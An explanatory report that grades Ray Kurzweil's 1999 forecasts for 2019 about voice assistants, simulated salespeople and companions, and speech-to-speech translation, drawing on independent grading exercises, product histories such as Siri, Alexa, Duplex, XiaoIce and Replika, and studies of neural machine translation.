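# Kurzweil's 1999 predictions of AI assistants, speech translation and language understanding for 2019, and how they turned out

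## What Kurzweil predicted in 1999 and how the predictions were graded

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a machine that reads printed pages aloud to blind people and later developed commercial speech recognition systems. He is at least as well known for his technology forecasts for specific years, many of which appeared in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Four of its chapters describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, all in the present tense.

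Much of the 2019 chapter concerns language. In it, people talk to computers as they would to a human assistant, do business with simulated persons, and speak to foreigners through machine translation. In this report, an assistant is software that takes spoken or written requests and carries out tasks for its user (Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant were the familiar examples by 2019). An automated personality, which Kurzweil also called a "simulated person" or "virtual personality", is a simulated person with a chosen character that people talk to. Speech recognition only turns spoken words into text, so a machine can be excellent at it and still be hopeless at natural-language understanding, which means working out what an utterance means well enough to answer it or act on it correctly.

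Speech-to-speech translation turns speech in one language into speech in another. Kurzweil's "translating telephone" does this during a call. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

### The forecasts

The table gives Kurzweil's own words, with the extent of use he attached to each forecast.

| Year | Subject | Kurzweil's wording | Extent |
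|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Keyboards | "Keyboards are rare, although they still exist." | Almost everyone has stopped using them |
| 2019 | Talking to computers | "People communicate with computers the same way they would communicate with a human assistant" | Speech and gesture make up "most interaction" |
| 2019 | Choice of personality | "Users can model the personality of their intelligent assistants on actual persons" | No share given |
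| 2019 | Business | "The vast majority of transactions include a simulated person" | "Vast majority" |
| 2019 | Assistants dealing with assistants | "conduct transactions on his or her behalf with other automated personalities" | "Often" |
| 2019 | Companions | "relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers" | "Beginning" |
| 2019 | Teachers | "Most learning is accomplished using intelligent software-based simulated teachers" | "Most" |
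| 2019 | Translation | "high-quality speech-to-speech language translation for most common language pairs" | "Routinely available" |
| 2019 | Turing test | "computers have not yet passed a valid Turing Test" | A consensus, with growing controversy |
| 2009 | Translating telephone | "is commonly used for many language pairs" | "Commonly" |
| 2009 | Assistants | "Intelligent assistants have become a primary interface for interacting with information-based services" | "A primary interface" |

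Kurzweil predicted the translating telephone for 2009. The prediction is easy to misdate because his chapter on 2019 also mentions translation, but there he assumed the device already existed and predicted better quality across most common languages. Testing the translating telephone against the phones of 2019 therefore gives the prediction ten extra years to come true.

Kurzweil's predictions about assistants follow the same pattern. In the chapter on 2009, programs that combine speech recognition with language understanding handle simple purchases and enquiries well but tend to be "narrowly focused" on particular kinds of task. The chapter on 2019 drops that restriction, and handling a broad range of tasks turned out to be the hard part.

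Kurzweil's Turing test prediction is odd because it forecasts a failure. He expected frequent reports of machines passing the test and thought informed observers would reject these reports because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short.

### Capability, adoption and date

Most of these sentences contain several claims. The one about keyboards contains a capability claim, which is a forecast that a machine can do something at a stated quality. In this case, computers must handle speech and gesture so well that ordinary work no longer needs typing. The sentence also contains an adoption claim, a forecast of how widely people use the technology, which requires that nearly everyone has given up the keyboard. Both claims are for 2019.

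A technology can work without people adopting it. Even if speech recognition were flawless, the prediction could still be false because people in open offices don't want to dictate their email. The technology could also arrive on time, but people might take fifteen years to change their habits, or never change them.

It is also unclear what counts as a keyboard. Kurzweil forecast that most portable computers would lack one in 2009. Kurzweil (2010) marked that forecast correct in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a long review of his own record, arguing that music players, cameras, phones and tablets are portable computers and mostly have no alphanumeric keys. One of his examples was the iPad, which draws a keyboard on its screen. On that reading, keyboards were already vanishing in 2010, even though people typed as much as ever. The 2019 sentence is more naturally read as a forecast about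 typing, since Kurzweil followed it immediately with an account of what people do instead.

The predictions differ greatly from row to row in how much adoption they require. Translation is "routinely available" if people can get it when they want it, while a prediction about "the vast majority of transactions" comes true only if shops, banks and their customers everywhere have changed how they do business. A forecaster who was equally right about the technology in both cases would still score very differently on the two.

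Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings would not require people to be in the same place and that human teachers would often be far from their students. These predictions looked false in 2019 because people mostly chose not to use the technology, which had existed for years. When the 2020 pandemic forced them to use it, the predictions began to look true within a few months, with no advance in the technology to explain the change.

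### The argument from computing power

Kurzweil derived his dates in three steps from a trend in the price of computing.

Kurzweil starts from the claim that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially. He traces the trend through several kinds of machinery, beginning with the 1890 US census, the first to use automatic tabulation. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes, and integrated circuits followed. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns and attributes it to feedback, in which engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. He holds that the growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the rate of growth itself increases.

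Next come the numbers. The book has a $1,000 computer performing about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. By 2019 a $4,000 machine performs 20 million billion, which is Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain (both prices are in 1999 dollars). Per dollar, that is

(2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 4,000) ÷ (10¹² ÷ 1,000) = 5,000

so a dollar buys 5,000 times as much computing after ten years. A 5,000-fold rise takes a little over twelve doublings, or one doubling just under every ten months.

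The last step in Kurzweil's argument is software, which a machine needs to understand language even if it has the brain's raw capacity. He expected the software to come from two sources. One was the neural network, a program whose behaviour is set by numerical weights learned from examples. He predicted that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, programs that improve by variation and selection. The other source was the brain itself. He expected scans to reveal how its regions are wired, and engineers to copy what they found. Enough hardware running the right design would then produce language ability.

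Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022) criticizes the first step in detail. Luu argues that Kurzweil got his doubly exponential curve by adding one very old data point, from before silicon chips, to the recent ones and fitting a line that then had to bend upwards. Luu also writes that chip engineers of the period widely expected smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the old gains in speed, but Kurzweil looked only at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism that produced it.

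Kurzweil did rather better on software. A reader who returned in 2020 to an earlier scoring exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), commented that people in 1999 would have dismissed a forecast that neural networks would be widely used, and that Kurzweil's errors were more in hardware and biology. This is one person's impression, but the part about neural networks is hard to dispute. The neural networks that later mattered most for language were language models, which are trained to predict missing or following words in text.

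The argument, if it works, supports the capability claims, but there is a bigger gap between it and the adoption claims. Kurzweil limits the law to measures such as price, performance and capacity, and concedes that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will win. The three steps don't show how quickly customers would start buying their insurance from a simulated person, and the book doesn't really give a basis for saying "most" or "vast majority".

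### The 2020 grading

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the most systematic check of the 2019 chapter. He had earlier co-written *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which used the book's forecasts as one of five case studies.

Armstrong divided the chapter into 105 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a community blog. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and rated them as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). They had to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the pandemic and how bold or trivial each forecast was.

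Of 46 people who signed up, 34 returned marks and 24 of them worked through the whole list, for a total of 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

(The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.) About a quarter of the judgements were at least somewhat favourable, and more than half were entirely negative. The graders agreed moderately well. The average standard deviation per statement was 0.97, whereas an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2.

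This is a bad result, but it is a poor guide to the forecasts about speech and assistants, because the 105 statements also cover medicine, warfare, art and a great deal of virtual reality. The virtual reality forecasts lowered his score considerably. Among the statements marked false, Slashdot lists phone calls with three-dimensional images so good that people mistake them for physical presence, and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. The two forecasts that scored best were that an underclass would persist, which would have been fairly safe to predict in any century, and that privacy would remain a political issue while databases recorded people's every move.

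### Kurzweil's own marks

Kurzweil has never published figures comparable to Armstrong's. His 2010 review covers the chapter on 2009, which he divided into 147 forecasts. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually repeat.

Kurzweil graded a forecast "essentially correct" if it had not come true by its date but he expected it to within a few years. He defends this grade by saying that he forecast by decade, so a slip of a year or two should not count as a miss. As an illustration, he cites a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If the first computer to pass does so in 2033, Kapor wins and the money goes to his chosen foundation. But Kurzweil describes Kapor's real position as being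 that this was centuries away, if it would ever happen, and suggests that his own view would have been closer to the truth.

The question is reasonable, and Kurzweil would have the stronger case on the general direction of change. But the book describes 2009 and 2019 separately, so a ten-year delay moves a prediction from one description to the next. The "by decade" rule can't excuse that, though it can excuse a two-year delay, which leaves the prediction close to its original date.

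Critics mostly objected that Kurzweil graded himself generously even apart from the question of dates. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie was willing to allow some latitude on timing, but he objected that many forecasts came with "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil defended his forecast of display glasses by saying that some existed, and his forecast of "commonly used" translating telephones by pointing to phone apps that appeared at the very end of 2009. He also marked the forecast that people would typically carry a dozen networked computers as essentially correct, partly because he counted each processing core in newer multi-core chips as a computer.

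Rennie also used one of Kurzweil's own principles to criticize him. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because inventions usually fail through bad timing. A forecast with the wrong date would have been little help to a company that had planned its products around widespread speech translation in 2009, even if the forecast was later called essentially correct.

Independent graders scored the 2009 chapter far below Kurzweil's own 86%. Armstrong reports that nine volunteers judged 42% of the forecasts they assessed to be true or weakly true and 46% to be false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because he thought even 30% was well above chance for such specific forecasts. Nobody has a good way to calculate what chance would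 be here. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's forecasts on Wikipedia and put his accuracy at 7%.

Some of this spread comes from how graders counted the predictions. Kurzweil found 108 forecasts for 2009 in the book when he first replied to a critic, and 147 when he wrote his review; Armstrong's volunteers worked from 172. If four sentences depend on the same failed assumption, a grader may record four misses or one, depending on whether they count the sentences separately. But counting alone can't explain the difference between 42% and 86%. Most of it must come from how each grader interpreted words like "common" and "typical", which Kurzweil read very generously.

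### Right but late

By 2020 several people were defending Kurzweil by pointing out that his chapter on 2009 seemed to describe 2019 fairly well. Perhaps he had predicted the right events but expected them about ten years too early.

One version of the idea is that everything arrives ten years late. The other is that progress runs at half the speed Kurzweil expected, so a development he predicted for *t* years after 1999 arrives 2*t* years after 1999.

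| Forecast for | Fixed ten-year delay | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

The fixed-delay and half-speed explanations agree about the 2009 chapter, so its success in 2019 can't decide between them. They differ on the 2019 chapter. One reader of Armstrong's results gave fixed delay a 15% probability and half speed 25%, leaving most of the probability on neither. Armstrong expected a less regular pattern, with some forecasts right, some premature and some wrong. He also pointed out that most of the predictions stay true once they become true. Kurzweil's score will therefore tend to rise over time under any explanation, and a higher score in 2029 would not by itself confirm fixed delay or half speed.

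The date when each forecast came true provides a sharper test. The end of 2026 corresponds to 2016 on Kurzweil's timeline under the fixed delay, and to about 2013 at half speed, so his 2019 forecasts would not be due yet on either schedule. Any that had already come true by then would be ahead of both. Part of a forecast can also be ahead, since a technology may be able to do what he predicted long before people use it as widely as he predicted.

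## Automated assistants and simulated personalities

Kurzweil imagined the assistant of 2019 as a single character with several jobs. The companies that built such products split up these jobs and did some far better than others. This section therefore tests four forecasts: speech as the main way to use a computer, an assistant that carries out tasks, a simulated person who serves customers, and a companion.

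### How an assistant handled a request

Siri began as an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple soon bought the company behind it and built Siri into the iPhone in 2011. Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 on the Echo, a smart speaker that responds to spoken requests, and Google Assistant followed in 2016.

According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), Siri's makers had always wanted to put an assistant on a smartphone, but only later realised that speech recognition from firms such as Nuance and Vlingo had become good enough to be the main way of using it. Speech also spared people from typing on a small screen, which many disliked.

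A device first has to detect when someone is talking to it, so it listens constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Apple's *Hey Siri* explains how an iPhone does this. The phone cuts the sound into slices of a hundredth of a second. A small neural network takes about twenty slices at a time and estimates the probability of each of roughly twenty classes of sound. A running score rises if the right sounds come in the right order, and if it passes a threshold, a larger network repeats the check before Siri activates. Apple's servers then check once more and cancel the activation if the speaker said something like "Hey Seriously".

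Servers did most of the remaining work, beginning with speech recognition. The software then had to turn the text into a form a program could act on. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon did this for "skills", the extra functions that outside developers added to Alexa. Alexa sorted each request into an *intent*, one of a fixed list of request types, and then filled *slots* with the details. A horoscope skill, for example, had an intent for fetching a horoscope and a slot for the date. The developer wrote the list of intents, some sample sentences and the web service that carried out the request. Developers had built more than 25,000 skills by November 2017, and Google and Microsoft had released kits that followed similar principles.

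A week before the Siri app's release, its co-founder Tom Gruber described a similar design in *Big Think Small Screen* (2010). Siri held models of everyday activities, such as seeing a film or eating out, and matched the user's words against them instead of analysing the grammar of the sentence. It relied on outside services for the rest of the task. When Gruber wanted a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, Siri combined several services covering reviews, locations and bookings.

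The example in this table is invented. It assumes a restaurant skill whose developer programmed it to make bookings and change their times.

| Step | "Book a table for two at Rosa's tomorrow at seven" | "Move it to eight if my sister's train is late" |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Correct text | Correct text |
| Intent | Make a booking | Change a booking |
| Slots | Rosa's; two people; tomorrow; 7 pm | 8 pm (no slot exists for the condition) |
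| Action | Books the table and reads out a confirmation | Moves the booking to 8 pm immediately |

The follow-up fails even though the skill picked up every word. Its developer didn't design it to handle "if", and it can't look up trains. It can't use Alexa's other functions either, because Amazon blocked them while a skill was open. Kumar and colleagues explain that Amazon isolated skills to stop outside developers from degrading Alexa's own features, and concede that this made the interaction less natural.

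Some follow-ups did work. In his demonstration, Gruber asked Siri what was happening nearby at the weekend and then said, "How about San Francisco?" Siri kept the weekend and changed the place. A new city is an easy case because it replaces a detail already in the request. Gruber told his audience that both the speech recognition and the language understanding were often wrong.

A human assistant would have no trouble with the sister's train. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would talk to computers as they would to a human assistant. By that standard, the design itself fell short, however good the speech recognition became.

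### Speech and the keyboard

The companies' own totals suggest that speech was well established by 2019, but surveys and logs are better evidence. In January 2019, Amazon said it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, and Google said its Assistant would be on a billion devices by the end of the month. Google's total includes phones with Assistant installed even if their owners have never spoken to it. According to the undated biography on TEDxBeaconStreet's *Tom Gruber* page, Siri was used more than 2 billion times a week.

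Voicebot's *Smart Speaker Consumer Adoption Report* (2019) reports that 66.4 million American adults, more than one in four, owned a smart speaker in January 2019, up from 47.3 million a year earlier. Two-thirds of owners in the same survey asked their speaker questions at least monthly, and nearly 40% did so daily, according to Voicebot's *Smart speaker owners agree that questions, music and weather are killer apps* (2019). These figures suggest that about one American adult in ten asked a smart speaker a question on a typical day.

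Tawfiq Ammari, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, worked with researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo to study what people said to their smart speakers. They obtained the logs of 170 people with Alexa or Google Home speakers, covering parts of 2015 to 2017, and interviewed another 19. The logs contained about 259,000 commands, according to Mozilla. On days when they used the device, Alexa owners averaged 18 commands and Google Home owners averaged 23, although the median for Google Home was 10.

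Most of these commands were for music, searches or household devices, chiefly lights. In 17% of log entries for Google Home and 11% for Alexa, the speaker had failed to interpret a request or had treated ordinary conversation as one. Google and Amazon log errors differently, so these figures don't show that Alexa was better. One man complained that he had to tell the speaker in his kitchen to "turn the kitchen light off" rather than just "turn the light off".

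Ammari's volunteers used speech often, but mostly for things that had never needed a keyboard. They asked for an album instead of pressing a button on a stereo, and told a smart light to turn on instead of using a wall switch. People still typed their emails and reports. Even if every adult had owned a speaker and used it as heavily as the volunteers did, keyboards would have been about as common as before.

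Kurzweil had already missed an easier version of this forecast. In his chapter on 2009, he predicted that people would create most of their text by dictation. In his 2010 review, he conceded that most text was not dictated but still marked the forecast "partially correct", citing a dictation app that had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. The app was good evidence that phones could take dictation, but it had been out for only about a month when the forecast fell due, which left little time for most writing to shift to dictation.

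### Buying by voice

Shopping is the clearest test of whether people would hand a task to an assistant, because Amazon had both the assistant and the shop. In August 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year, citing two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures (quoted in Gizmodo, 2018). About 90% of those who tried voice shopping did not try it again, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018). Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered no others.

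Surveys gave far higher figures. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest 'voice-commerce' virtually nonexistent* (2018) cites a September 2017 survey in which 57% of smart speaker owners said they had ordered something with the device. Part of the gap comes from what each figure covers. Voicebot (2018) points out that someone may have bought by voice in an earlier year but not yet in 2018, and that The Information's figure may include countries where voice shopping was rarer than in the United States. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 57%, and some owners probably remembered more voice shopping than they had done.

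Amazon later reported better news, which Reisinger (2018) relays in *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season*, but a tripling is hard to interpret without the starting figure. If 2% of owners had been buying by voice, for example, a tripling would bring the share to only 6%.

The dispute hardly matters for Kurzweil's forecast. If the 57% figure was right and still held in January 2019, when about a quarter of American adults owned a speaker, roughly 15% of adults would have ordered something through one at least once. Kurzweil expected a simulated person to be involved in the vast majority of *all* transactions.

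Alexa owners were some of Amazon's keenest customers, so a general reluctance to buy from the company doesn't explain the result either. Quartz cites a 2017 survey in which American Alexa owners spent about $1,700 a year at Amazon, compared with $1,300 for Prime subscribers. They bought things on a screen, perhaps because it is easier to compare ten kettles by looking at them than by hearing a list read out.

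### Simulated people on the telephone

Kurzweil's simulated salesperson was meant to be as good as a human one. Automated telephone systems in 2018 were nowhere near that. In *Google Duplex*, a summary of his work at Google, Leviathan (2018) writes that they still struggled with simple words and commands. The following year brought some improvement. *Hello, This Is Artificial Intelligence. How Can I Help You?* (Vanian, 2019) reports that people who rang about a cable bill or a broken internet connection were increasingly talking to software, and that Google, Amazon and the software firm Twilio were promoting it to call centres. But the companies sold these systems to handle basic questions and leave the complicated ones to human staff.

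Duplex, Leviathan's own project, reversed the arrangement by telephoning restaurants on a customer's behalf and booking a table in a convincingly human voice, with pauses and "ums". Google demonstrated it in 2018 and extended it to more phones in 2019.

Two reporters tried it on more than a dozen restaurants for the New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). A waiter at a Thai restaurant took a booking from a man with an Irish accent, who laughed and denied being a robot when asked. He was telling the truth, because Google had given the call to a person in a call centre. People made three of the reporters' four successful bookings. Google said that about 25% of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and that a human stepped in at some point in about 15% of the others. This works out as

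25% + (15% × 75%) ≈ 36%

so a person took part in more than a third of the calls, and the software managed a little under two-thirds alone.

That is a respectable share, and the one automated call that the reporters witnessed was impressive. The restaurant's manager asked for the date and party size several times, then asked whether there would be any children. The software replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Google also said it used human callers when it was uncertain whether a restaurant took reservations, which is unrelated to how well the software could converse. But this is evidence about only one narrow task. Duplex could improvise an answer about children because Google had trained it on restaurant bookings, and users could not have it call an insurance company to dispute a decision.

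Duplex is also the nearest thing in 2019 to Kurzweil's forecast of assistants dealing with other assistants, though it spoke to restaurant staff rather than to another assistant. Google offered the service for restaurants that took reservations only by phone. Where a restaurant had automated its bookings, two programs could exchange the details without a voice or a personality.

Automated trading provides many such exchanges, but only on a very generous reading. Trading programs have no personality and hold no conversations, so they give little support to a forecast about simulated persons. Kurzweil counted them, along with foreign exchange dealing, to support a different forecast, that at least half of all transactions would be online by 2009. By that measure, software was already doing business with software on a huge scale.

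### Companions

The companion forecast is much more modest. Kurzweil predicted only that people would be "beginning" to have relationships with automated personalities in 2019, and by then at least one such personality had a very large audience.

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014 and gave it the character of an 18-year-old girl. Li Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft reported that it had communicated with more than 660 million users since its release, and that an average session lasted 23 conversational turns, whereas asking for the weather takes one or two. Microsoft used turns per session as its measure of success and designed XiaoIce to increase it, so the average has to be interpreted with some care. Long conversations show that people liked talking to XiaoIce, or at least found it hard to stop, but not how many users thought of it as a friend.

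Replika, an American app released in 2017, offered each user their own companion. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier trained a chatbot on the text messages of her dead friend Roman Mazurenko so that people who missed him could talk to an imitation. This is very close to Kurzweil's idea of modelling a personality on a real person, although he had assistants in mind. When Vivian Ta and colleagues studied Replika's early users in 2020, many described the app as a source of company and emotional support.

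The forecast was true in 2019 for companions, if "beginning" means that a noticeable number of people had them. The evidence is weaker for caretakers and lovers, which Kurzweil put in the same sentence, but it is still far better than the evidence he accepted in 2010 for a similar forecast. He marked as correct the claim that "virtual partners" had become popular for sexual entertainment, and his main example was Second Life, an online world where the partner is usually another person using an avatar.

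### Generous and strict grades

Kurzweil rated his predictions about assistants lower than most of his others. In 2010 he marked his prediction of spoken interfaces for 2009, often with animated faces, only "partially correct". He wrote that the capabilities existed but were not ubiquitous and probably would not be for some years. He gave the same mark to his forecast that intelligent assistants would be a primary way of using information services, because no product yet combined all the elements, though Siri, then a few months old, came closest.

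Stuart Armstrong was more generous in 2012, when he graded ten of the forecasts for 2009 himself. He thought the passage on spoken interfaces described Siri almost perfectly, except for the visible face, and rated it weakly true. He counted anything that happened by the end of 2011, which included the iPhone version of Siri, released less than three months before that cutoff.

A strict grader would object that the missing face matters. Kurzweil compared making a purchase to a video call in which "the person is simulated", whereas Siri offered a voice and a list of search results, and few people bought things through it. Both grades are defensible for 2009, since Kurzweil expected assistants to be narrow at that stage, and Siri was. A generous grade is much harder to defend for 2019, when assistants still lacked a face, hardly anyone shopped with them, and people used keyboards to write.

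### Assistants and agents after 2019

An assistant built on a language model could reasonably be asked to change the booking to fit the sister's train. Such a model can use the whole request and the earlier conversation, rather than having to fit each sentence into one of a developer's intents. It can work out that it needs the train time before it changes the booking, and call the two services in that order. It still needs access to both services, and it can get the order or the details wrong.

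All three companies set out to rebuild their assistants in this way. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. A month later, Google said that Gemini, its language-model assistant, would replace Google Assistant on most phones, but it later extended the changeover into 2026. Apple had the most trouble. It postponed a more capable Siri in March 2025 and announced in January 2026 that the new version would rely on Google's Gemini models.

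If anything, advances in conversational AI increased keyboard use. Many people first used a capable language model by typing in a chat window, so speech did not become the usual way to converse with machines even as they became much better at conversation.

Buying through an assistant also became more practical. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users of ChatGPT buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat, though the user still had to confirm the order and the payment.

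For an agent (a program that carries out a task over several steps) to shop on its own, other companies' software has to be able to identify it and check what it is allowed to do. Google published two protocols for this in 2025. With Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a description of its abilities so that other agents can find it and pass it work. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, the user gives permission by signing a digital mandate, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets below a certain price, and the seller and the payment company can check the purchase against it.

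This is recognisably what Kurzweil described, without the personalities. But his prediction about adoption is still far from coming true. A "vast majority" of transactions has to include groceries, bus fares and rent, and tapping a card on a reader involves no conversation.

Companionship doesn't require shops and banks to change how they work. A person needs only a phone, and a language model can keep up a conversation about almost anything. Kurzweil predicted only that people would be beginning to turn to simulated personalities for companionship by 2019, and some were already doing so with XiaoIce and Replika. Under either version of the theory that he was right but late, this would not have happened until 2029 at the earliest.

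## Speech translation between languages

Kurzweil's forecast about translation depended much less on public adoption than his forecasts about assistants did. It required only that high-quality speech-to-speech translation be "routinely available" for "most common language pairs" by 2019, even if people rarely used it.

Kurzweil's prediction is hard to judge because he set no test for "high-quality" translation. A translation that is good enough for buying a train ticket may be dangerous in a hospital. Quality also depends on how quickly the translation is needed. With written text, the software has the whole sentence before it starts, and the reader can reread the result. In turn-by-turn speech translation, one person speaks, then waits while the machine speaks the translation. Continuous translation begins while the person is still talking, as a conference interpreter does.

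Kurzweil didn't specify a speed in his forecast for 2019, so translating after each speaker's turn would satisfy it. The translating telephone, which he predicted for 2009, also has to work during a call.

### How an early error spreads

Most speech translation systems in 2019 ran three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribed the speech, a second program translated the text, and a speech synthesiser read the translation aloud. Each program used only the output of the one before it, so the translation program couldn't use the recording to resolve an unclear word.

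In this invented example, an English tourist is talking to a Spanish pharmacist.

| Step | Everything works | Recognition misses one sound |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist | "I can't take aspirin" | "I can't take aspirin" |
| Speech recognition | I can't take aspirin | I can take aspirin |
| Text translation | No puedo tomar aspirina | Puedo tomar aspirina |
| Speech synthesis | Clear Spanish | Clear Spanish |

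The translation and synthesis are flawless in both columns, so the wrong sentence is as fluent as the right one and the pharmacist has no reason to suspect a mistake. Small error rates also add up. If each of the three programs got 95% of sentences right and their errors were independent, the chain would get 0.95³, or about 86%, right.

Even a word-perfect transcript can be mistranslated, because people don't speak in punctuated sentences. In *Skype Translator*, Lewis gives an example from Microsoft's translation feature for Skype calls, a Spanish remark meaning "You have a daughter, right? She's very beautiful." The Spanish for "right?" is "¿no?". Without the punctuation, the software treats the "no" as part of the next phrase and tells a parent that the daughter is not very beautiful. Microsoft added a fourth program between recognition and translation to remove "ums" and false starts and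 add punctuation.

Microsoft also had trouble finding suitable examples to train its translation software on. Such software learns from texts that exist in two languages, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament, where people speak more formally than they do on the phone.

### Google's neural system

For years Google Translate used phrase-based translation. It divided a sentence into words and short phrases, found likely translations for each in a table learned from existing translations, and arranged them into a plausible order. This worked badly when the right translation of a phrase depended on a word far from it in the sentence.

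In 2016 Google began replacing it with a neural network, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe in detail. One part, the encoder, turns the sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of text. Its bottom layer reads the sentence in both directions, so each vector can reflect the words on either side. Another part, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. If *x* is the original sentence and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the pieces of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is

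P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

Each choice therefore takes account of the entire original and everything the decoder has written so far.

The decoder uses a method called attention to find the relevant part of the original. Before the decoder produces each new piece, a small network scores every encoder vector and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The decoder then uses the weighted average of the vectors. When it translates "the red car" into Spanish, for example, it can put most of the weight on "car" before "red", because Spanish usually puts the colour after the noun.

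Earlier neural systems had struggled with rare words missing from their fixed vocabularies. Google's system could split words into smaller pieces, so "feud" became "fe" and "ud". It could combine its roughly 32,000 pieces to form names and words that weren't in its training data.

Google asked people fluent in both languages to score translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They compared the old system, the new one and human translators on 500 sentences for each language pair. Four of the six results were:

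| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The last column is the source of Google's much-repeated claim that it had cut translation errors by about 60%. It is really the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For Chinese to English, this is

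(4.26 − 3.69) ÷ (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60

This was a large improvement for a single change of method, and the Spanish score was already very close to the human one. But the test used isolated, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Wu and colleagues say the raters did not always understand a sentence without its context, which may be one reason even human translators scored only about 5.

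### The dispute over human parity

Two years later, Microsoft's Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their best system matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers rated how well each English sentence conveyed the Chinese original on a scale from 0 to 100. The system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5.

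Microsoft used "human parity" to mean that the test found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. The machine could still make mistakes, and Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or subjects. Scores for human translations also varied a good deal. Another set, which the organisers of a research competition had used as their reference, scored only 62.1.

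The scores of products that people could use matter more for judging Kurzweil's forecast. In the same test, the October 2017 version of Microsoft's public translator scored 56.0, and that of Google Translate scored 54.1. The system that reached parity combined the outputs of several research models.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the claim of parity with professional translators as judges. When asked which version of a single sentence conveyed the meaning better, the judges chose the machine translation 50% of the time and showed no significant preference. When given whole articles, they chose it only 37% of the time and clearly preferred the human version. Professional translators judged both the sentences and the articles, so the change probably came from the added context rather than the judges' expertise.

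In a six-sentence article about an app, for example, the judges could now notice that the machine had given the app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Each of the machine's names might seem acceptable on its own, but together they suggest three different apps. The system translated one sentence at a time, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

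Conversation depends on context at least as much as a news article does. For example, the phrase "No, the other one" is hard to translate into a language with grammatical gender unless the translator knows what the speakers are discussing.

### What a traveller could use in 2019

Alex Waibel, a computer scientist who says he proposed speech translation at MIT in 1978, built his first system in 1991. It had a 500-word vocabulary and took several minutes to process speech. Kohn (2019), in *Is the era of artificial speech translation upon us?*, describes the products available in February 2019. Skype's translator handled speech in ten languages, or 45 language pairs. Google had just added an interpreter mode to its home devices, so a hotel receptionist could ask Google Assistant to interpret for a guest. Google's translation app could also interpret on a phone.

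Interpreter mode worked on phones in 44 languages by early 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Say what?*, and more than a billion people a month used the Google Translate app, including some who only translated text. Still, speech translation almost certainly was "routinely available" and covered most of the common language pairs.

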